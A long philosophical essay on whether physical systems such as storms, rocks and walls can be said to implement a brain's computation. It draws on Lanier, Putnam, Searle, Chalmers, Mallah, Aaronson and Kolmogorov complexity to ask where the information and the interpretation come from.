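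Turing showed that no machine can predict, for every program, whether it will halt. If one could, we could build another that predicted whether it would itself halt and then did the opposite. Bédard works through the argument for a program that adds one to a number. Rice's theorem gives the general result that no method can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do.

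This doesn't undermine Lanier's argument, because his list contains only finite-state machines. Even for Turing machines, we can often tell whether two particular programs are equivalent. We don't need to test the computer with the key, because we built it to combine the storm with the key and then run p. It will therefore respond to every input exactly as p does.

### What has to be true of the brain

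This argument fails unless your brain has an equivalent program. It has one if only finitely many of its states and inputs make a difference, and if each state and input together determine the next state. We could then list every transition in a table, and a machine could look up each next state. Every finite table is computable, so we don't have to assume separately that the brain's changes are. If infinitely many states matter, for example because quantities in the brain vary continuously, we would also need to ask whether those changes are computable.

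Turing gave a reason to expect a finite number of states of mind. Bédard quotes his explanation that if there were infinitely many, some would be "'arbitrarily close' and will be confused". Turing was discussing a clerk doing a calculation, who has to tell one stage of it from the next. His reason is less convincing for a whole brain, because two states that nobody can tell apart now may lead to very different states later.

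Penrose denies that the brain's changes are computable. He argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that mathematicians understand things no algorithm could, and he looks to quantum physics for an explanation. Lanier says anyone who disputes his search will have to join Penrose in seeking "a fabulous quantum element in the brain". But if the brain were an ordinary quantum computer, its changes would still be computable, because, as Bédard notes, a Turing machine can simulate one. The simulation may take exponentially longer, but running time doesn't affect whether a program exists.

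Penrose therefore needs a physical process that no Turing machine can simulate. The Deutsch–Wolfram thesis about simulating physics would rule this out. Bédard accepts a version of the thesis, but whether it is true remains an open question. Penrose also needs infinitely many states to matter, since otherwise the table would exist whatever the physics. He could instead say that a table with all the right transitions would still not understand anything, but that would be an objection to computational functionalism, not to the computer's existence.

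A limit on precision would make the number of relevant states finite. Suppose one number for each of a hundred billion neurons captures everything that matters, and only about a thousand values of each number make a difference. Ten bits can distinguish a thousand values, so a trillion bits would describe the whole state. Describing a real neuron surely takes more than one number, but the description stays finite as long as each number has limited precision. Precision might be limited because random noise in the brain swamps smaller differences, or because experience depends only on coarser detail.

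Even without such a limit, a finite program could follow a continuous brain closely for one lifetime. If small errors double every second, each additional second requires one more bit of precision in the starting values. Eighty years is about 2.5 billion seconds, so each value would need about 2.5 billion extra bits, which is still a finite amount. This assumes that the brain follows computable laws and that a close approximation is good enough. The program could also include the results of random events in the brain, provided that only finitely many of them matter in a lifetime.

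Someone who thinks experience depends on the exact values, to infinitely many decimal places, can reject this argument. On that view, there may be no finite program equivalent to your brain, and so no p to combine with the storm. But the same person should already have objected when the surgeon replaced the first neuron, because no real chip would match it that precisely.

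## What the programmer or the search contributes

If the computer that reads a storm as your brain exists whether or not anyone builds it, then every program exists whether or not anyone writes it. The code for next year's tax software already exists, just as the number 48,170,233 existed before anybody counted that far. That makes it puzzling what programmers do. One answer is that they select one string from an enormous number of possible strings, which takes information. Asking where that information came from changes how we see Lanier's storm.

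### Finding one book among all of them

Jorge Luis Borges's 1941 short story *The Library of Babel* describes a library that holds every possible book of a fixed size, including the true story of your death and a great many false ones. Each book has 410 pages of 40 lines, with about 80 characters to a line, and the only symbols are 22 letters, the comma, the full stop and the space. At 80 characters a line, a book has 1,312,000 characters, so there are 25 to the power 1,312,000 different books, a number with more than 1.8 million digits. *The Artifice of Babel* takes this count from William Goldbloom Bloch's study of the story's mathematics, and adds his estimate that about 10⁸⁴ books would fill the known universe.

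The library as a whole is easy to describe. A program of a few lines could print all of it by starting with a book of blank spaces, treating the 25 symbols as digits, and adding one until it ran out of books. A single volume is usually much harder to describe. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. (Changing the programming language alters this length by no more than a fixed amount.) K is perhaps a few hundred bits for the whole library and about 6.1 million bits for most of the volumes in it, which is as much as a volume holds. Identifying a book by its shelf number doesn't shorten the description, because if we shelve the books in the order in which the program prints them, a book's shelf number is its text read as a number.

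Some volumes can be specified in fewer bits than others. The narrator's father once saw a book that repeats the letters MCV from the first line to the last, and anyone who knows that can write out the whole book. Ordinary prose has patterns too, so a novel takes fewer bits than a book of random characters. Tolerating misprints saves very little. Every book has 31,488,000 near-copies that differ from it in one character, and a reader who would accept any of them needs about 25 fewer bits, out of millions.

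Borges's librarians look for shortcuts. One proposes to find book A by first consulting a book B that gives A's position, and to find B by consulting a book C. But the library has a book B for every position A could have, so finding the right B is no easier than finding A.

Writing a book is equivalent to finding it in the library. The first character an author types rules out 24 of every 25 books, the second rules out 24 of every 25 that remain, and after 1,312,000 characters one book is left. Dennett applies the idea to software in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), where he uses the name "Library of Toshiba" for the collection of programs his laptop could run. He credits Rolf Wasen with observing that some of these programs are under a megabyte long and would do wonderful work for Dennett, but that no human programmer or program-writing program will ever create them. A programmer explores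 the collection with what Dennett calls a style, a set of habits that leads quickly to some programs and puts neighbouring ones out of reach.

Borges had already described such a library in *The Total Library* (1939), as one "which chance would organize and which would eliminate intelligence". Chance could produce the books without intelligence, but to get any use out of them, somebody still has to know which one to take down.

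K measures only information, but selection can also take computation. Aaronson borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 is 1591, but are slow to find the prime factors of 1591 on their own. The number already determines its factors, so the slow person lacks a calculation rather than information. The rules of chess likewise determine the best move in every position, so a program that played perfectly would need hardly more information than the rules contain, though Aaronson puts the calculation at something like 10⁶⁰ steps. A particular person's brain is harder to specify, because nobody knows of a short set of rules that picks it out.

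### How complex the machine has to be

Suppose that a machine M turns the storm's data, s, into the program for your brain, p. Write K(p | s) for the length of the shortest program that prints p when it gets s as input. There is a lower limit on how simple M can be:

1. The shortest description of M takes K(M) bits.
2. Put in front of it a fixed instruction to build the machine described, feed it the input and print the program that results. Call the length of this instruction c.
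3. Together these make a program of K(M) + c bits that prints p when it gets s.
4. K(p | s) is the length of the shortest program that does this, so K(M) + c can't be smaller.

It follows that

K(M) ≥ K(p | s) − c.

The constant c is the same for every storm, machine and brain. It would be far larger than an eight-bit example, but it is negligible next to a program as large as a brain's, which may be quadrillions of bits long.

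If the storm has nothing to do with your brain, its data doesn't make p easier to describe. K(p | s) is then about the same as K(p), and M must be at least about as complex as your brain's program. Nobody could prove this of a particular storm, because no method can calculate K for every string. But if the storm's bits are as random as coin tosses, the chance that they shorten the description of p by k bits is roughly 2⁻ᵏ. Even for 1,000 bits, that is about one in 10³⁰⁰.

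Real storms aren't quite like coin tosses, and they share some things with your brain, such as the laws of physics. If the shortest description of you is the kind Leuenberger proposes, which locates you in the history of the universe, data from a storm on Earth might shorten it a little, but the machine would have to supply the rest of the description.

Norton (2009) describes a similar thought in *Does a Rock Perform Every Computation?*, which he had during a talk by the philosopher Mark Sprevak. He was ready to believe that a falling rock computes, given a suitable map from its states to those of a normal computer, but guessed that the map "would need to be as richly structured as a computer". The inequality supports his guess for a machine that has to produce a brain's program from unrelated data.

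If the machine uses a lookup table, your brain is stored in the machine, and someone could open the machine and read p off the table. But a person who has only the scrambling key from the eight-bit example can't tell which program it was for, because combining it with each of the 256 possible storms gives a different program. If the storm is random, neither the key nor the storm alone gives any information about your brain. You need both, and they play interchangeable roles in the arithmetic.

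The storm and the key have different histories, though. The weather produced s independently of you, and then somebody worked out the key from s and p. If your brain had been different, the key would have been different but the storm would have been the same. If somebody had instead picked a key at random and then arranged hailstones to suit it, the storm would have been the part made to fit you. So we can learn from the inequality how complex the machine has to be, but we need the machine's history to learn how the information about your brain got in. In Lanier's story, any other random string of the same length would have worked as well as the storm.

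### What happens in the café

Lanier partly recognized this when he banned lookup tables as cheating and proposed a search instead. The ban excludes one way of arranging the information, but the machine must still contain it. The inequality applies to any machine that turns s into p, whether somebody designed it or found it by searching. If the storm is unrelated to you, a search can't find a simple machine that works, except by extraordinary luck.

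Lanier could answer that nobody put anything into the machine, because it was already in the Ultimate Computer Store. That's true, but as with Borges's library, a short program could list the store's whole stock, while picking out the right computer takes information. Suppose every computer has a stock number. Anyone who has the hail data, the stock list and the number of the matching computer can reproduce your brain's program, so the number must be about K(p | s) bits long. The shopper didn't have this number on entering the store, and must have got it somewhere.

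The mind the search finds depends on the copy in the café, not on the hail. Lanier's shopper checks each computer against the running copy of your brain. Each comparison gives only a yes or a no, but the shopper finds the stock number by counting the rejections. If we replace the copy of your brain with a copy of Dennett's and keep the same hail and stock, the shopper goes home with a different computer, which runs Dennett. If we keep your copy and change the hail, the shopper also goes home with a different computer, but it still runs you.

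Dennett describes another case in which success depends on seeing the target. A space pirate called Rumpelstiltskin will release the planet if a truth-checking program correctly answers a thousand true-or-false questions about arithmetic. Random questions will almost certainly miss a good program's weaknesses, but if the pirate can read the program first, he can construct a question that defeats it. The possible questions are the same in both cases, so his advantage comes from having information about the program.

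Lanier compares the search to codebreaking, but an ordinary encrypted message contains information that the storm lacks. A typical modern cipher has a key of 128 bits, however long the message is. If such a key turns a page of gibberish into a long letter, then by the inequality nearly all of the letter's information was in the gibberish. The codebreaker can also recognize the right key without a copy of the letter, because almost every wrong key gives nonsense. The storm is more like a message encrypted with a one-time pad, so the shopper does need the copy to tell which key is right.

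The exception would be if the shopper tried the simplest designs first and found one, with a description of only a few thousand bits, that read the hail as your brain. K(p | s) would then be at most a few thousand bits plus c, so nearly all the information about your brain would be in the hail. This would be the magic that Lanier was after. No theorem rules it out, but a shopper who saw this would have good reason to suspect that somebody had encoded a brain scan in the hailstones. If it was luck, the storm would still be as good a copy of your brain's program as one on a disk.

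The shopper could instead use a general test that doesn't refer to your brain, such as whether a computer can hold a sensible conversation. The search would then need only enough information to state the test, and would make up for the rest with computation, as a search for perfect chess play does. It might well find a mind, but there would be no reason to expect that mind to be yours, and whoever wrote the test would have had to draw on what they knew about minds.

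### A waterfall that plays chess

Aaronson discusses the argument, made by some philosophers, that a waterfall can be said to compute anything. Each possible starting state of the waterfall leads, by the laws of physics, to a different final state. If we label each starting state with a chess position, and the final state it leads to with a good move in that position, then the waterfall plays chess under these labels.

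Aaronson says that anyone who tried to use a waterfall to play chess would need an efficient procedure to convert a chess position into a starting state, and another to convert the final state into a move. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such procedure would solve the chess problem by itself. He conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and needs about the same time and memory. He doesn't prove this, and a proof would need a precise account of the physics of waterfalls.

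Aaronson argues that every computational problem comes with an assumption about how we write down the question and the answer. This is his reply to anyone who objects that he gets his result by insisting on "reasonable" labels. If people always wrote whole numbers as lists of their prime factors, factoring would be trivial, but only because someone had already factored each number to write it down. Likewise, a description of the waterfall that already includes good chess moves describes more than the waterfall.

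Computer scientists ran into the same difficulty when they tried to define the hardest problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time. They wanted to count a problem among the hardest if a device that solved it would let you solve all the others efficiently. But every problem passes this test, because you can ignore the device and solve the others directly. The usual remedy is to make the method that translates one problem into another much weaker, for example by letting its working memory grow only with the logarithm of the input's length. Aaronson concludes that calling a chess computation equivalent to a waterfall means something only if we can translate between them by a method too weak to play chess or simulate waterfalls. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) adopts the same condition.

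This test and the complexity inequality detect different tricks. A computer with a scrambling key does almost no work beyond flipping certain bits, so a limit on working memory wouldn't expose it, but the length of the key would. A translator for the waterfall might be quite short, because the rules of chess are short, and we would detect the trick by how much calculating the translator does. To say that the storm or the waterfall does the computing, we would want a translator that was short and could do little calculation.

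### A table that talks

A large enough lookup table could carry on one side of a conversation. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block used such a machine to argue that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet process information differently. On his view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system producing it processes information.

In the blog post *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, asks where such a giant lookup table (GLUT) would come from. A multiplication table for the numbers from 1 to 100 needs 10,000 entries. A table for conversations of twenty remarks, with ten words to a remark and a vocabulary of 850 words, needs about 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵. A table that could replace a human brain would not fit in the universe. Yudkowsky is willing to ignore its size, but not how improbable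 it is that a table would talk about its inner life the way people do.

The obvious explanation for the table is that somebody took a specification of a human brain and calculated all its responses in advance. The table then produces talk about consciousness for the same reason a mobile phone does, which is that a person is at the other end. If somebody instead generated a vast number of random tables and chose this one, the explanation lies with whatever made the choice. Yudkowsky argues that a philosopher who simply stipulates that the table arose by chance has made the choice, by describing this table rather than any other. He ends with a table that somebody really did draw by luck, which he thinks would not be conscious because there has "got to be more to it than inputs and outputs".

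This is convincing as a way of tracing information, and Lanier's shopper is a good example of something that points to one item in a bin. The claim that the trail has to end at a conscious mind is less convincing. Dennett disputes Penrose's suggestion that the ideas behind an algorithm need a conscious mind to have them, arguing that natural selection finds good designs without understanding them. Human brains came about this way, and eventually so did human talk about consciousness. Yudkowsky says only that one "generally" finds consciousness at the end of the trail, which allows for a first case with no earlier conscious mind behind it.

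His table only retrieves a stored answer, whereas the computer in Lanier's café converts the hail into your brain's program and then runs every step of it. A functionalist can therefore deny that the table has a mind and still accept that this computer has one. Tracing the information to its source shows that the hail didn't supply it, but doesn't change what the computer does.

### Whether origin matters to experience

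Suppose engineers build a computer from a scan of your brain, and a freak accident assembles another that matches it gate for gate and starts in the same state. Given the same inputs, the two computers go through the same states, and they would respond in the same way to anything that might happen to them. Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance implies that their experiences are the same, since it mentions only a system's organization and current state. If only the designed computer felt anything, its past would have to make a difference now, even though the machines' separate histories have left no difference between them. Yudkowsky's verdict on the lucky table doesn't count against this, because he objects to its being a table.

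The case that origin matters to meaning is better. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends by name and moves into his house, and nobody notices anything wrong. Davidson says that Swampman nevertheless doesn't recognize the friends, because it has never met them, and that it means nothing by the word "house", because it never learned the word from contact with houses. He doubts that it has thoughts at all.

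Davidson was writing about thought and language rather than about what it is like to be in pain. His view implies that Swampman feels nothing only if experience depends on that kind of meaning. Some philosophers accept that it does. Fred Dretske explained experience as a form of representation, and explained what a sense organ represents by what it evolved to do. Since Swampman has no evolutionary history, Dretske accepted that it has no experiences. Many people would sooner give up the theory than believe that Swampman feels nothing when it screams with its hand on a hot stove. Davidson's own claim is easier to accept, partly because its consequences don't last once Swampman has lived in the house for a month and had plenty of contact with it.

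Lanier's search matters more here than it does for experience. Suppose the computer from the store seems to remember your first school. The shopper chose it because it matched your brain, which was partly shaped by that school. If you had gone to another school, the shopper would have chosen another computer. A causal chain therefore connects the school to the memory, as one connects a face to a photocopy of its photograph. A computer that matched your brain by luck would seem to remember the same school, but nothing would connect that memory to the school, and the computer would have had it even if you had never been born.

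People who say that a program owes its mind to its programmer may therefore mean that the programmer's brain was the source of the information in the program, that it chose this program over others, or that it gives the program's symbols their meaning. One person can do all three, but often nobody does. With tax software, much of the information comes from the legislature, the programmer chooses among countless programs that would calculate the same tax, and the numbers stand for money because of what taxpayers and officials do with them. In Lanier's café, your brain is the source of the information, and the shopper, which could be a simple machine that compares outputs, does the choosing. When a computer matches your brain by luck, no brain supplies the information or does the choosing.

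The claim about meaning offers the most promising objection to minds in machines, which is that a program's symbols mean something only to the people who use them. But if having experiences required someone else to supply the meaning, you wouldn't have any experiences. Evolution and learning put the information in your brain and did most of the selecting, without a programmer, and nobody outside you decided what the firing of your neurons stands for.

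## Whether anything computes apart from an interpreter

Somebody may have to decide that your neurons are computing, even if nobody has to decide what they stand for. A physicist could describe every signal in a brain or a laptop without mentioning programs. If computing is only a way people choose to describe some objects, whether a storm computes depends on who is describing it. For a computational functionalist, whether the storm has experiences would then also depend on who is describing it. Hilary Putnam and John Searle made arguments of this kind a few years before Lanier published his.

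### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam claims to prove that every ordinary open system realizes every finite-state machine. An open system is one that its surroundings affect, so a rock qualifies. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) goes through the proof before arguing against it.

Take a machine that has two states, A and B, and alternates between them without any input. We watch a rock for three minutes. Light and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly, so Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Let s1 be the whole range of states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the range for the second minute and s3 the range for the third. We now say that the rock is in A whenever it is in s1 or s3, and in B whenever it is in s2:

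```
minute   1    2    3
rock     s1   s2   s3
label    A    B    A
```

The rock has gone through A, B, A, as the machine's rule requires. We assumed only that the rock didn't repeat itself, so the method works for any machine without input if we divide the time finely enough. Putnam also extends his result to machines with inputs and outputs, but in that case the object must already produce the right outputs.

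In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle says that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. By his account, a big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs. He doesn't prove this. The philosopher Jack Copeland later gave a proof but rejected the conclusion.

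Searle thinks a better definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, for example by requiring the right causal relations between states. His main point is that computational states "are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics", and he thinks no tighter definition would change that. He compares computers with carburettors. People can make either from various materials, but a carburettor has to have a particular physical effect, so nobody suggests making one out of pigeons. A computer only needs states that somebody can treat as 0s and 1s.

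But people's freedom to choose labels doesn't show that the facts depend on the labels. Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, points out that one observer may describe an object as round and another as rubber, although neither property depends on an observer. Similarly, many mappings may fit one physical system, but whether any of them meets a stated condition doesn't depend on an observer. If "0" and "1" are just names for states that affect one another in certain ways, a functionalist can drop the names and say that experience depends on the effects. The functionalist then needs a condition that brains meet and rocks and walls don't.

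Lanier keeps the storm fixed and varies the computer that reads it, while Putnam and Searle vary the mapping. Lanier's computer converts the numbers in a snapshot of the storm into your brain's program and runs every step, whereas a mapping doesn't do anything. The computer would also have done something else with other numbers. Putnam's construction doesn't apply to a snapshot, because a single state contains no sequence to label.

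Lanier's argument becomes equivalent to Putnam's when he turns to the moving storm, because the "computer" he looks for there is only a mapping, like Putnam's. A good reply to Putnam therefore also answers that stage of Lanier's argument. It doesn't answer the café stage, where a computer actually runs your brain's program.

### The computer detector and the qualia dial

In a footnote, Lanier says he was encouraged and disappointed to find that Searle had reached a similar conclusion first. He thinks his own view goes further, because Searle leaves some room for computers to exist objectively in the right context. Lanier thinks computers exist only in the way that language does, for beings who experience them.

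Lanier argues that heat is a useful concept because a device can distinguish it from gravity, and he asks whether anyone could build a device that detects computers, including alien ones that look nothing like ours. Such a device would need a standard for what is not a computer. Physics explains everything a Macintosh does, down to its transistors, so he thinks a Martian would see it as the same sort of thing as a toaster or a rock. He claims that any test general enough to recognize an alien computer would also find computers in a meteor shower and everywhere else. He concludes that what makes something a computer is "our way of thinking about its potential, not its observed actuality".

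But we can test a thing's potential by trying it out. We can set five lamps to 00110, see whether they change to 01111, and repeat this for the other 31 starting rows. Lamps wired as the five-cell machine will pass, but five raindrops whose motions happened to match one trace almost certainly won't. Lanier's detector finds computers everywhere because it only examines recordings.

The fact that physics can do without computers doesn't help him much either. He concedes in another footnote that instruments can detect chemicals, even though physics could in principle do without chemistry. He suggests that things exist to different degrees, and that chemicals exist more than computers do. But if instruments can detect chemicals even though physics could do without them, the same might be true of computers.

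Lanier's stronger point is that somebody has to design the test by deciding which object to examine and which differences in it to count. He thinks "best fit" definitions of a computer only hide this step. He imagines aliens whose instruments show them every state of his neurons as he writes about language. To them, a chair and the neural activity of thinking about a chair are both temporary disturbances in the same physical fields, so they might put the two in one category and never notice words. He says they would need a hint to divide up the world as we do.

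He may be right that they would need a hint to think of the test with the lamps. But once they had thought of it, the result wouldn't depend on how they usually divided up the world. Similarly, someone who has never heard of prime numbers needs a hint before checking whether 17 is prime, but the hint doesn't affect the answer.

Lanier's own theory is that experience selects one way of dividing the universe into things. He thinks the universe is continuous and that we could divide it in infinitely many ways, though not in every way we might invent. Brains and computers exist only under some of these divisions. He compares consciousness to a radio with a dial that might be marked "qualia", philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience. The dial selects one division, so that you experience the neurons in your brain rather than their momentary combination with a plate of pasta.

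In Lanier's account, the dial has no content of its own. All the details of an experience are in the physical world, particularly in the neurons, and he expects a complete correlation between the state of his brain and what he experiences. Nobody turns the dial, because the choice is implicit in perceiving. He says it isn't sensible to ask whether each person has a dial or the universe has just one, because dials aren't in physical space.

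*If a tree casts a shadow is it telling the time?* takes the more modest position that a tree has performed a computation when somebody uses its rings to count years. This ties computing to use, which we can observe. Lanier can't rely on use, because he wants to explain why brains exist as distinct things, and nobody uses your brain the way people use tree rings.

Lanier's dial doesn't explain why you experience your brain and not your brain plus the pasta. The dial is supposed to select the brain, but nothing about it can explain why it selects the brain, because Lanier has put all the details in the physical world. The position of a real radio's dial explains which station you hear because moving it changes the circuit. Lanier's dial has no position that we could describe separately from the experience it selects, so it only gives the selection a name. The account also seems circular, since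 experience picks out the brain and the state of the brain fixes what the experience is.

He does call experience "mysterious, certainly", and he may mean the dial only to mark where the mystery is. But if experience correlates completely with the state of the brain, we could learn from the correlation which physical differences matter, and we wouldn't need a dial. The question behind the dial is still a good one, because many overlapping physical systems include your brain or parts of it, and a functionalist also has to say which of them has your experiences.

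### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers replies to Putnam that a physical system implements a machine only if the causal relations between its states mirror the machine's rule. Putnam's rock mirrors only a trace, the sequence of states in one run. Under the rule, A leads to B, but if a cloud had covered the sun in the second minute, the rock might have entered a state with no label. A rule also covers states that don't occur in a particular run. Suppose we add a state C, which leads to A. Putnam's labels don't define what it would be for the rock to be in C, and they give us no reason to think that it would then go to A.

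So Chalmers adds a counterfactual condition. For every transition in the rule, if the system were in a state with the first label, however it got there, it would go to a state with the second. He compares this to the law of gravity. If bodies attracted one another only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual circumstances, we wouldn't call that attraction a law.

Putnam had already answered a related objection by saying that counterfactuals depend on vague judgments about which possible worlds are most similar to ours. Chalmers avoids this reply because his condition covers all, or perhaps most, situations in which the system is in a given state, not just those most like the actual one.

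The condition blocks the stage of the storm argument where Lanier reads recorded motions as a running brain, because he matches only one run. It is still too weak, though, as Chalmers goes on to show. Suppose that the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably passes through a series of states whatever happens around it. Suppose it also contains a dial, a part that could have been in any of many positions and stays where it is. Marks on the rock could serve as the dial. We can then label the combined states of the clock and dial like this:

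| | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dial at 1** | A | B | A |
| **Dial at 2** | C | A | B |

In the actual run the dial is at 1. If it had been at 2, the rock would have gone through C, A, B, as the rule also requires. With enough dial positions, we can include every state of any machine that takes no input. A clock with a dial therefore passes the test for your brain's program, at least if the brain receives no input.

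The condition also has a drawback, since it makes experience depend on things that never happen. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) discusses this in a classification of 14 objections to consciousness in digital systems. It sorts the objections by level (inputs and outputs, algorithms, or physical implementation) and by force, from challenges that leave digital consciousness possible to arguments that it is impossible. It places triviality arguments and worries about counterfactuals at the level of physical implementation and gives them the lowest degree of force. This seems right, because a computer might be conscious for some reason other than what it computes.

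Campero and colleagues report the philosopher Colin Klein's argument that whether something computes depends on what it could have done, while consciousness presumably depends only on what it does. Anaesthesia, for example, presumably works by stopping neurons that would otherwise have fired, and not by affecting neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. The argument is weak because it presumes this. Testing it would mean disabling only the silent neurons and checking whether experience changed. A functionalist can also say that what a system would do is a fact about how it is now, as a bridge's ability to carry a lorry is a fact about its steel today. However, Campero and colleagues are right that anyone who thinks experience depends on what a system could have done but didn't must explain how. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised this worry with a machine whose extra parts never move.

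Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, claims that every open system goes through the trace of a given run over some finite period. This is weaker than Putnam's claim, but it is enough if counterfactuals don't matter to experience. Bishop argues that they don't by using the story of the surgeon against functionalists. As Mallah describes this version, each new component produces a fixed series of outputs, correct only for the inputs that actually arrive. The person's behaviour never changes. If gradual replacement can't remove experience, the finished brain is conscious, although none of its parts would have responded properly to any other inputs.

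Mallah answers with another operation, in which the surgeon removes neurons without replacing them. By extreme luck, the remaining neurons receive exactly the signals that the missing ones would have sent, so they fire as before and the person can't notice a change at any stage. Yet the last piece of brain is too small to have a mind. Experience must have dwindled without the person noticing, so the lack of a noticeable change doesn't show that experience stayed the same.

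This saves the counterfactual condition, but Chalmers's original story also relies on people noticing when their experience fades. His defenders could answer that Joe, the man in that story, has a complete working system in his head, whereas Mallah's patient has only a remnant that depends on lucky signals. It is easier to believe that such a remnant could be badly wrong about itself. If this answer works, it also counts against Bishop, because his components supply lucky signals too.

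### States with separate parts

The clock and dial pass the counterfactual test because each state of the machine is a single label with no internal structure. In *On implementing a computation*, Chalmers (1994) had already developed his account for machines whose states are lists of values, which he calls combinatorial-state automata. Each value must belong to a different region of the physical system. The five-cell machine has five values, so implementing it requires five separate parts, each of which responds correctly to its neighbours for all 32 rows. A brain described neuron by neuron requires billions of parts, each of which responds correctly to every combination of states the others could be in.

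A clock with a dial doesn't have these parts, and neither does a storm that somebody has matched to your brain by listing its total states. The requirement also rules out Lanier's last stage, the asteroids, unless each asteroid would respond as its corresponding neuron does, whatever the rest of the swarm did. A single processor that updates simulated neurons one at a time can still meet the requirement if each neuron's number has its own place in memory and would have changed correctly if the others had been different. Functionalists who accept this requirement can't treat all computers that calculate the same function as equivalent, because it also matters how a machine divides up its states.

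Separate regions are not enough. Mallah's counterexample is a set of scales. Suppose there are weights of 1, 2 and 4 grams, each with its own spot on the scales. Each weight's presence or absence represents a binary digit, so the eight combinations represent the numbers from 0 to 7, and the pointer shows the number. The pointer's position is labelled "prime" at 2, 3, 5 and 7 and "not prime" everywhere else. The scales seem to test correctly whether each of the eight numbers is prime, and each digit is in a separate place. But the scales only add the weights, and whoever wrote the labels worked out which numbers are prime. With more weights and other labels, the scales could "compute" any yes-or-no function.

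Chalmers had noticed a similar problem, in which every region receives a copy of the whole previous state and the rest of the supposed computation comes from how the states are labelled. He didn't think it was urgent, because the memory each region needs would grow exponentially. Mallah thinks a definition that fails in this way makes implementation trivial, however impractical the machine is.

He proposes two rules about information. The first is that the physical state behind a value must not reveal the earlier values that produced it, unless the value itself does. The scales break this rule because a pointer at 5 reveals that the 4-gram and 1-gram weights are present, which the label "prime" does not. The second is that the physical state behind one value must not reveal the other simultaneous values. This rules out counting the three binary digits of a single quantity, such as a length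 of 5 centimetres, as three separate parts. A clock and dial also break the second rule, since their position reveals every value at once.

Mallah recognizes that his rules exclude too much. The voltage in a real circuit may carry slight traces of the inputs that produced it, so an ordinary laptop could break the rule about earlier values. He therefore allows voltages to be divided into ranges that don't overlap, with differences within a range ignored. The scales are still excluded, because the label "prime" covers separate ranges around 2 and 3, around 5, and around 7, and a pointer in the range around 5 still reveals which weights are there.

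He makes another exception for a grid of bits in which only one bit is on. That bit's row and column both depend on every bit in the grid, but they can count as two independent values because rows and columns are part of the grid's own structure. The exceptions are reasonable, but to apply this one we must already know which structure belongs to the physical system and which we added, which is close to what we wanted to learn from the rules.

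### Causes, functions and short descriptions

*What is a physical realization* (Giunti, 2017) says that neither philosophers nor AI researchers share a precise definition of realization, the relation that Putnam's theorem is about. Schweizer, in *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account* (2019), thinks there is no deep fact for such a definition to capture. He accepts that almost any system can count as implementing almost any computation, and regards computational descriptions as conventions that people adopt when useful. Treating a system as a computer helps us predict the behavior of a laptop, for example, but not of a stone.

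Schweizer argues that implementing a computation doesn't require causal structure, using the example of a person who follows a Turing machine's instructions by hand. He writes down each configuration of a small machine that turns 01100 into 01110. He says that none of these lines causes the next, yet the sequence implements the computation simply because it is correct. But the lines are only a record of the computation, which a photocopier could also produce. Schweizer carried out the computation itself by reading each line, following the instructions and writing the next.

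An engineer can easily accept Schweizer's view, and he argues that it doesn't threaten any scientifically plausible computational theory of the mind. But a computational functionalist about experience can't accept it, because whether you are in pain doesn't depend on whether anyone finds a description of you useful.

On mechanistic accounts such as Piccinini's, having the right causes isn't enough; a physical system computes only if it is a mechanism with the function of computing. Storms don't have functions, so these accounts rule out every stage at which the storm itself is supposed to compute. The difficulty with these accounts depends on where functions come from. If they come from design or evolution, a computer that assembles itself by accident computes nothing, while a factory-made computer with identical gates does compute. A functionalist would then have to say that only the factory-made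 computer has experiences. A function could instead be a part's present contribution to some goal, but then we need to know whose goals a sealed simulation serves.

We could also accept only mappings with short descriptions. A mapping from an unrelated storm to your brain has to contain nearly all the information about your brain, so this rule excludes the storm at every stage. The prime labels on the scales have a short description, but someone has to calculate to apply them. To exclude these labels, we would also have to limit how much calculation a mapping can require, as Aaronson does for the waterfall that plays chess.

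Some critics object that Putnam's state A is unnatural because it combines unrelated conditions of the rock. Chalmers doesn't use this objection because he thinks whether something has a mind should be an objective matter, and he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could settle it. Kolmogorov complexity provides an objective scale, at least up to an additive constant, but it doesn't determine the point on that scale beyond which something should no longer count as having a mind.

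Limits on calculation may also exclude too much. Engineers know how to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. If someone ran a brain simulation that way, we would need the key and a lot of calculation to recognize it. A strict limit would imply that the simulation had no experiences because it was hard to read, which seems a poor reason.

These difficulties matter less to engineers, who can decide how much interpretation they are willing to do for a given job. *A Perspective on Putnam's Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) looks for an algorithm that takes a physical system and identifies the machine it "naturally" implements, with an emphasis on practical use. But if practical use determines what counts as natural, then what the system computes still depends on an interpreter.

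### One run, several computations

Even if one of these conditions excludes storms and rocks, an ordinary computer may still carry out more than one computation in a single run. Campero and colleagues describe a logic gate whose output is 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for 1, the gate computes "and". If 5 volts stands for 0, it computes "or". Both readings are correct for every possible input, so the counterfactual condition doesn't rule out either one. A functionalist doesn't need to choose between them, because they differ only in the names of the states, and the parts affect one another in the same way on both readings.

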